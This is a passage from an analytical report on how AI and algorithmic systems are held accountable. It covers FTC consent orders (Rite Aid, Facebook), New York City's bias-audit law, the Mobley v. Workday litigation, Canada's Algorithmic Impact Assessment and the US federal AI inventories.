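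The order dealt well with access to evidence. Any supplier Rite Aid hired had to agree by contract to provide everything it needed for the assessment, so Rite Aid could no longer accept a disclaimer in place of test results. The order was weaker on checking the assessments. It required an independent assessor only for data security, so Rite Aid could do its own assessments and report them to its own board. The FTC could demand the records at 14 days' notice but was not required to.

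FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wanted other companies to treat the order as a "baseline" for algorithmic fairness programmes (Bloomberg Law, *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice*, 2023), but it legally bound only Rite Aid. The settlement included no fine, although the FTC had also accused the company, by then bankrupt, of breaking a 2010 data security order. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, more than three years before the ban was due to end, so it never had to run the tests on a new facial recognition system.

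### Facebook's outside assessors

In 2012 Facebook settled Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allegations that it had misled users about privacy. The consent order required it to maintain a "reasonably designed" privacy programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years. FTC officials called these assessments audits and expected them to show whether the company was complying.

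Gray found these assessments much weaker than audits. Facebook's managers wrote assertions about their privacy programme and chose the criteria, and the assessor then looked for evidence that the assertions were true. In her example, an assessor would check that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor would try to create an account with a weak one. Google's assessments under a similar order covered seven general points, such as whether it had a written privacy programme and employees working on it.

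In 2017 the accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", in an assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, in late 2015, Facebook learned that the developer of a personality quiz had sold users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica (Engadget, *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017*, 2018). The data concerned 87 million people, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment after the scandal became public.

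The quiz had collected the data in 2014, before the period that PwC was assessing, but Facebook discovered the sale during that period. Gray saw no sign in the public versions of Facebook's and Google's assessments that the assessors had dealt with breaches discovered during their work. Those versions are heavily redacted, so the hidden passages may mention such breaches. She also found no evidence that the companies had mapped where users' data went. Without such a map, an assessor would struggle to notice data leaving through an app.

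In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken the 2012 order. The agency alleged that Facebook had let apps collect data about users' friends, even when those friends had chosen stricter privacy settings, and had enforced its rules for developers inconsistently. The penalty was about 9 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. The FTC argued that it probably could not have won more in court, because judges compare penalties with those in earlier cases. The U.S. District Court (2020) approved the settlement and also described the breaches as allegations.

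Under the second order, the assessor must now gather facts independently, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on what managers say. Facebook must provide all relevant privacy information, according to an FTC fact sheet, and only the agency and an independent committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove the assessor. The committee must discuss privacy risks with the assessor both with and without managers present. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify that the company is complying and risks civil and criminal penalties if the certification is false.

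According to the FTC, the new assessor reported several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The stricter rules probably help explain why these findings differed from PwC's, but the programme had also grown, so there was more to criticise. In May 2023 the agency alleged that the deficiencies posed substantial risks to the public. It proposed banning Meta, as Facebook's parent company was now called, from making money from children's and teenagers' data. Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) noted that redactions in the public version left the assessor's findings unclear.

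Meta disputes the FTC's power to rewrite the settlement without the company's consent. The FTC decided that it had this power, but an appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025, and the two sides were still filing briefs a year later. The second order gave Facebook a more capable assessor, but three years after the FTC acted on the assessor's findings, Meta was still contesting that action.

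### Accuracy claims for hospital AI in Texas

Texas used its own consumer protection law to challenge a specific claim about AI accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It had advertised that the software's "severe hallucination rate", the rate at which it makes serious false statements, was less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement and said his investigation had found that the company's figures were likely inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, and no court ruled on the figures.

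Such a low rate is hard to establish. If the rate is per summary, a company would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. The result also depends on what counts as severe and who decides.

The settlement requires Pieces either to explain what any figure in its advertising means and how the company calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its claims consistent with the auditor's findings. Pieces must also tell hospitals about harmful uses of its products that it knows or should know about. These terms help a hospital judge the software before buying it, but they don't require anyone to study whether doctors notice the errors that remain.

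### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

A change of government can undo a consent order. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of providing a tool that generated false product reviews, and the resulting order banned it from offering the service. The agency set the order aside on 22 December 2025, concluding that the alleged facts did not break the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the agency to review all its orders for such burdens, and Rytr's was the first it set aside, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

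When the FTC set aside its Rytr order, it objected to condemning a service merely because customers might misuse it, Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* took this to mean that the FTC would want evidence of consumer harm before calling a practice unfair. The FTC could still bring a case like the one against Rite Aid, in which it described customers whom employees had searched or turned away. Deception cases should be less affected, because the agency said it would still pursue companies that mislead consumers about what their AI can do (quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*).

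The FTC has since turned to the largest developers, confirming in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena gives investigators access to records that no voluntary commitment obliges a company to hand over, but it does not mean they have found a violation.

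Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". If the courts reach these claims, they will have to consider how people, including children, actually used the chatbot, which testing the model alone would not show.

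### Whether liability discourages promises

A company that can face legal action for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Gray saw this problem in the privacy orders, because Google and Facebook had essentially told users in lengthy policies they had no privacy, which made misuse of their data harder to prove. Rite Aid's first supplier made no claims about accuracy, and the FTC sued only Rite Aid. A cautious lawyer might likewise advise the software firm to delete its sentence about bias audits, and an AI developer to replace "we will" with "we aim to".

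It is hard to measure how often this happens because companies rarely explain why they did not make a promise. When Anthropic weakened its scaling policy in February 2026, it gave reasons other than legal liability. Customers also push companies to make promises. A hospital choosing between two products may reject the one whose maker will not state an error rate, so Pieces had a commercial reason to advertise an error rate.

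A company that says nothing about its AI system can still face an unfairness case. The FTC acted against Rite Aid even though the company had hidden its system from customers. But the agency needs evidence of injury, and people who do not know that a system was used to assess them are unlikely to complain. In many cases the FTC would have to find the harm without an evaluation to guide it, and if it follows the reasoning in Rytr, it will not act on potential misuse alone.

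Required disclosure can fill part of this gap, but the Texas settlement requires it only when Pieces advertises a figure. The company could avoid explaining its error rate by no longer publishing it. To prevent this, legislators would have to require every supplier to publish its error rate, including those that make no claims about accuracy.

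## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using some hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are public. Under consumer protection law, by contrast, a company can often escape scrutiny by saying nothing about its AI. The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

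### What employers must do

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City. It places no duty on the companies that make the tools, because most of them are based outside the city. In the hiring example, the bank would have to arrange an audit, but the software firm would not have to help.

Employers that use these tools must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but the employer pays the auditor's fee. Researchers have run experiments on this payment arrangement in pollution control. The auditor calculates how the tool's results differ by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law does not require the auditor to look at age, disability or religion.

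The bank then posts a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different process, but the bank can refuse the request unless another law, such as one protecting disabled applicants, requires it to agree.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so the total fine for ignoring it is unclear. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming a single violation that continues every day.

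### How an employer decides whether it is covered

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, lists the three situations that count under DCWP's rules:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
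- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had led to.

Suppose two banks buy the same hiring program. The first rejects everyone who scores below 50, so it must have the program audited. The second weights the score at 30 per cent, and work experience and qualifications at 35 per cent each, so it does not need an audit, even if it rejects the same people. Applicants cannot see these weights, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge an employer's view that its tool falls outside the law.

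Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved in the audits. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. The definition also excludes programs whose weights a person sets by hand, even if that person intends them to discriminate. Other laws prohibit such discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not require an audit that could reveal it.

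DCWP revised its rules twice before adopting the final version in April 2023. Of the 46 public comments on the last round, 13 came from civil society organisations and 13 from software developers and employment law firms, according to the preprint of *Auditing Work*. Labour unions were poorly represented, although the law concerns people looking for work.

Wright and colleagues would instead define the tools by their purpose. Any system that turns information about applicants into a simple score or ranking would need an audit, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would stop the second bank from avoiding an audit through its choice of weights. It would also remove any incentive the present definition may give employers to rely less on software.

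### What the auditor calculates

The auditor mainly calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. Suppose a hiring tool passes 160 of 400 applicants in group A (40 per cent) and 105 of 300 in group B (35 per cent). Group B's impact ratio is 35/40, or 0.875.

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.80 suggests that a hiring practice may discriminate unlawfully. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses the rule as a guideline for deciding which cases to examine more closely. Employers may be able to justify a lower ratio, and they can still lose a discrimination case with a higher one. Critics call the 0.80 figure an arbitrary bureaucratic compromise. Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed described it as a flawed target that auditors had to address anyway because their clients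 cared about it.

Local Law 144 does not mention the four-fifths rule or forbid any result, so a bank that publishes a ratio of 0.30 may keep using the program.

The ratio can also be misleading because many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity, and the city's rules exclude them from the calculation. The employer must still publish how many there were. Suppose another 300 people applied to the bank without stating their group, and the program passed 60 of them. The table shows how the ratio could change depending on which groups they belonged to.

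| Assumption about the 300 | Group A passed | Group B passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 160 of 400 (40%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.875 for B |
| All belong to group B | 160 of 400 (40%) | 165 of 600 (27.5%) | 0.69 for B |
| All belong to group A | 220 of 700 (31.4%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.90 for A |

The 300 applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. But the program passed only 20 per cent of them, compared with 38 per cent of the other applicants, so they are clearly not a random sample. The published ratio of 0.875 is therefore much less certain than it looks.

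Gerchick and colleagues, who examined 116 audits in 2025, drew attention to missing demographic data and the use of test data. The rules let an auditor use test data, which do not come from real use of the tool, when there are too few real records for a statistically sound result. For example, an auditor might run sample applications through the tool. The results could show bias in its scores, but not how the employer's own applicants fared.

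Employers that use the same tool can also pool their records. Suppose five employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and each passes 40 of the men. Four of them each pass 38 women, and the fifth passes 24. The fifth employer's ratio is 0.60, but the pooled ratio is 0.88, and all five may rely on the pooled data.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) objected in *Local Law 144* that this measure ignores the rest of the distribution. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which indicates equality. But the 20 highest scores might all belong to men, and an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would then see no women. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, which sells these audits and would have to use the measure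 itself.

An auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because an impact ratio based on a handful of people means little. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, and most of those concerned indigenous people. The statistical reason is sound, but applicants from the omitted groups learn nothing from the audit about how the tool treats their group.

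### Auditors' access to data

An auditor needs the tool's results and each applicant's sex and ethnicity to calculate even these simple ratios. The auditor also needs the program and its training data, which the vendor usually controls, to find out why a ratio is low. Groves and colleagues found that auditors faced "enormous practical and cultural challenges" in getting data from employers and vendors.

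The study's 17 interviewees came from 42 invitations, and some of the firms with published audits declined to take part. But much of the difficulty comes from the law, because a vendor with no duty to the city can refuse an auditor's request. An employer could demand access in its contract with the vendor, as the FTC made Rite Aid do with its suppliers, but Local Law 144 does not require this.

The rules are also vague about evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore reach different ratios for the same program and both comply. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. If the bank's auditor looks only at the scores, the audit will not reveal that recruiters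 have stopped opening applications below 50.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino ran into related problems when they built software to carry out the audits for their firm, Eticas. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the things other cities should handle better.

Groves and colleagues also found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Some auditors want to help their clients choose fairer tools, but the law requires only a report. Auditors who also advise on improvements may do more good for applicants, but they will later have to audit the results of their own advice.

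### Null compliance

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They behaved like job applicants, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards employers of Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. Employers may also send the notice directly to applicants, and the students would have missed those notices because they did not apply for any jobs.

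The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and a few may have hidden an audit they should have published. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." Outsiders cannot treat a missing report as a violation because they do not know whether the law applied, so the researchers could not count the employers that failed to comply.

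Twenty-six employers answered the team's letter, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law changed what that employer did, but the change may not have helped applicants, because nobody audits human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software they replace.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But people in the audit business told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.80, although it may have stopped using the tool. Selective publication would explain why the auditors'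 impressions differ so much from the published figures, though those impressions are not measurements.

Employers have a legal reason not to publish a bad audit result. An impact ratio of 0.65 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, which could cost far more than the city's fines. Neither the city nor the federal government has offered a safe harbour to employers that publish honestly. Wright and colleagues argue that a company's lawyers may therefore consider it safer to break Local Law 144 than to obey it.

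None of the published reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and they were hard to find. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, often without finding a report, and confused bias audits with privacy notices and diversity statements. Wright and colleagues recommend a common format and a central register, which would also let researchers track impact ratios over time. They still see some value in the law because it makes employers measure their results and ask whether they need the tools.

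### Enforcement by the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, but an applicant can rarely know whether an employer should have published an audit. The department received two complaints in two years.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective". The auditors had called 311, the city's information line, to ask about automated hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached DCWP. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

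The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. According to DLA Piper, the auditors blamed the department for not following its own enforcement workbook and not consulting the city's technology office. Much of this work only required comparing a public document with a list of legal requirements, so the department could have done it without access to the software.

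The city agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports. It promised to route complaints correctly, train staff and write down its procedures. It also said it would interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The interviews could matter most, because an inspector who watches recruiters work can judge whether they give a tool's score as little weight as the employer says.

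The department has become more aggressive since then. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, became its commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's guide, reports that he has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that he has shown an early interest in algorithmic decisions. He can also issue subpoenas. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

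The worker protection cases that DCWP publicised in early 2026 concerned laws other than Local Law 144. The department announced a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay, and won more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged illegal placement fees, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November 2026 there appeared to be no public record of a fine under Local Law 144, though the department may have unannounced investigations.

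New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study, broader than the bias audits, of how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees. The study could examine people's experience of the tools, which an impact ratio doesn't measure.

### Discrimination suits and Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law comes closer to holding employers responsible for results. Rejected applicants can sue over a practice that has a "disparate impact", meaning it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing, for example, that the job requires it. An employer may therefore have to justify a ratio of 0.70 in court, although such a ratio is not automatically unlawful.

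The EEOC settled its first case about algorithmic hiring in 2023, when iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 over software that automatically rejected older applicants. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and the states. Colorado has repealed its wider duties on AI, but Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. The Illinois statute also forbids using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

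The most important private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in California in 2023. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's recommendation software disadvantaged applicants because of their race, age or disability. Workday sells the software and did not consider hiring him itself, but in July 2024 the court allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' "agent" (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). If that theory succeeds at trial, discrimination law will apply to companies like Workday, which Local Law 144 does not cover.

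In May 2025 the court let people aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) stressed that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at this stage. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

Workday has lost most of its attempts to end the case early. In March 2026 the court held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. It dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because nothing in the complaint suggested that the software could detect either condition (Bussing, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In June the court allowed claims under California law, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies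 In Part Workday's Motion*). In July it refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting evidence. In 2025 they asked for the group-membership data that Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this, according to an order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025).

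In May 2026 the court also refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the tests were done to provide legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tested for bias, but the court did not think this waived the privilege, so a company can advertise its testing and keep the results secret.

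Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. *Behind the Privilege Shield* (Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross, 2026) says that Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its tests, and that privilege does not cover raw facts or reports to regulators. On either reading, companies have a reason to have their lawyers run a private test first. DLA Piper already suggests that New York employers consider a privileged review of their existing bias audits. An employer could use such a review to correct mistakes, or to learn which results to avoid publishing.

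The same ruling left the plaintiffs without the applicant records held by Workday's customers. The court found that Workday had no right to obtain those records on demand. When the plaintiffs subpoenaed other companies, some told them to ask Workday instead. The court encouraged everyone to work out the problem together. Auditors in New York face much the same division of records between employers and vendors, but they cannot ask a judge to resolve it.

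On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject proposed nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers decide whom to reject, and that each one chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. Workday also says that for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Applicants to the 112 employers that used a disputed feature reported the same rejections and silence as applicants to nearly 500 that did not.

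Some of these arguments benefit from gaps in the evidence. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, but also says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not record it. A New York bias audit would not have provided the missing age data, because Local Law 144 does not require auditors to examine age.

Private suits also depend on how well the plaintiffs' lawyers pursue them. In January 2026 the judge told the plaintiffs' lawyers that evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", Law360 reported. She will hear Workday's latest requests on 9 March 2027. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

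## Impact assessments required by law in Canada and the United States

An impact assessment covers more of a system's effects on people than a New York bias audit does, and the organisation usually completes it before using the system. Canada has required federal departments to complete these assessments since 2019, and the United States has a similar rule for federal agencies. Colorado passed a law extending the duty to private companies but repealed it before it took effect. California's version is in force, although the first filings are not due until 2028.

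### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes, or helps officials make, decisions affecting people's legal rights or interests. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. Its directive binds federal departments but is not an Act of Parliament. It exempts some bodies, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

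The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of decisions the directive covers, such as assessing benefit applications and appointing civil servants. The directive also covers partly automated decisions, so a department that used the hiring program from the earlier example would have to assess it even if officials made every appointment, but a private bank would not.

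The department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that produces a score. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials fill it in when they start designing the system and again before they launch it, and they must publish the second version. The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning measures to reduce the risk. The score takes four steps:

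1. Add up the points for risk. This gives the raw impact score, which can reach 169.
2. Add up the points for mitigation, which can reach 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum (in practice, 62 points), deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise, deduct nothing.
4. Divide the result by 169. Up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate), up to 75 per cent is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

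Suppose a department wants software to screen applications for a disability benefit and recommend which ones to refuse. The scores below are invented, but the maximums are real.

| Risk area | Maximum | Benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 26 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 92 |

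The raw score of 92 is 54 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. If the department scores 62 for mitigation, a deduction lowers the score to 78.2, or 46 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. If it scores 61, the system stays at Level III.

That one point matters because the level determines the department's duties. The table shows some of those duties as of April 2024. Amendments in June 2025 changed parts of the directive, but the duties still increase with the level.

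| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by qualified experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to applicants | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Who makes the final decision | Software may | Software may | A human must | A human must |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

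At Level II, the department could let the software refuse disability benefits with no official involved. The department might have earned the reduction with good safeguards, such as an easy appeal. But it could then drop one of the most important safeguards, a human decision.

Another weakness is that the instructions require officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it means that unknown risks are scored as low ones. If officials in the example could not answer risk questions worth eight points, the raw score would fall to 84, or just under 50 per cent, and the system would be rated Level II without any deduction. The second assessment should catch some of these gaps if officials have found the answers by then.

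Adding the areas together also reduces the weight given to a system's effect on people. Impact accounts for at most 52 of the 169 points, fewer than data. A system with the maximum impact score would need points from other areas to rise above Level II.

### How Canadian departments have complied

Departments published few assessments in the directive's first years. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early report in Research Money, found only one and noted that the defence department had failed to do an assessment. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, later counted 18. By August 2024 there were 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), an American research group. Its *AI Governance on the Ground* noted that nearly half concerned the immigration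 department.

In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, and many of those probably make no decisions about anyone's rights. Some systems are still in development and do not need a published assessment yet. As with New York's missing bias audits, the number of published reports does not show how many were required, so it is not evidence that departments ignored the directive in hundreds of cases.

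In a draft report of March 2021, the government's own reviewers warned that the directive's scope was too narrow and risked damaging public trust (Reevely, *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*, 2021). The government widened the scope in April 2023 and added requirements on bias testing and explanations (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). The June 2025 amendments added more detailed questions to the assessment. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations. Regular reviews have allowed the government to correct the directive, probably faster than a legislature could have amended a statute.

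The quality of the assessments has been uneven, as officials admitted to the World Privacy Forum. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns software that helps officers prioritise benefit claims. The software scored 30 for risk and 29 for mitigation, which made it Level I, so the department did not have to get an expert review or notify claimants. Although that may be reasonable if the software only changes the order of the work, claimants whose files are handled last may go without money for longer, and an expert could have checked whether this happened to some groups more than others.

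Systems at Level II and above must undergo expert review, and the department must publish the review or a summary before launch, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The department can choose an academic, an expert from another part of government or a contractor it pays. The directive therefore requires a qualified reviewer but does not guarantee that the reviewer is independent.

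The register adds little about how people work with the systems. Das and colleagues found that it describes technical features and efficiency in detail, but contains much less about officials' discretion, their training or how they handle uncertain results. They call these omissions "bureaucratic silences". Officials assembled the register from existing documents and presented it as an early version for public comment, so later editions may be better.

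A department that breaks the directive faces no fixed penalty. The Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate under Canada's Financial Administration Act, against the institution or individual officials. Its secretariat oversees compliance, but it also writes the questionnaire and helps departments fill it in. Ministers are unlikely to punish a department severely for a late questionnaire, and there appears to be no public record that they have. Publicity is the more practical sanction, but it works only if the department publishes the assessment.

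### American agencies and the Homeland Security inventory

Federal law in the United States requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses and to publish it where practicable. The latest combined list has 3,611 active or planned uses, 70 per cent more than in the last year of the Biden administration (Sanders and Schneier, *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, 2026). Most descriptions are a single sentence.

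The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, set the stricter duties in a memorandum in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train staff and offer people a way to appeal. OMB told agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply by 3 April 2026.

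On paper, this consequence is stronger than any in Canada's directive. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement and border control, provides an example of how it has worked in practice.

In May 2025, immigration officers began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints. Eight months later, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had still not finished the impact assessment, set up monitoring or created an appeal process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security published an updated AI inventory in July, three months after the deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had been happening to such systems in the meantime (FedScoop, *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions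 than it answers*, 2026).

The updated entry states that ICE has "sufficient monitoring protocols" for Mobile Fortify, but gives no monitoring results or error rate. It also states that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection operates (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). Both agencies belong to DHS, so even within a single department, one organisation can use a system while another has the evidence about it.

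In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the DHS inventory contained the required information. But that October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards, and that the public could not judge the systems' risks from the entries. The two findings are partly compatible, because the auditors were checking whether DHS had filled in the required fields, and an agency can fill in a field on monitoring without revealing what the monitoring found.

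DHS can also avoid the duties by deciding that a system is not high-impact. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact. It listed another 46 that OMB's rules presumed to be high-impact but that DHS had decided were not. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants to help officers find people to deport. DHS argued that the tool only supplies addresses, which officers check before they act.

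Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, considers this reliance on human review a fallacy. The argument for the exemption is at least incomplete, because an officer may check that an address is correct without asking why the software brought up that person and not another. DHS would have to study how officers use the tool to find out how much it influences them, and the exemption makes that kind of evaluation unnecessary. New York employers can similarly escape a bias audit by stating that a tool's score carries little weight.

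This practice was already in use under the Biden administration, which had a similar category. In 2024, DHS cut the share of its uses in that category from 33 to 20 per cent, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

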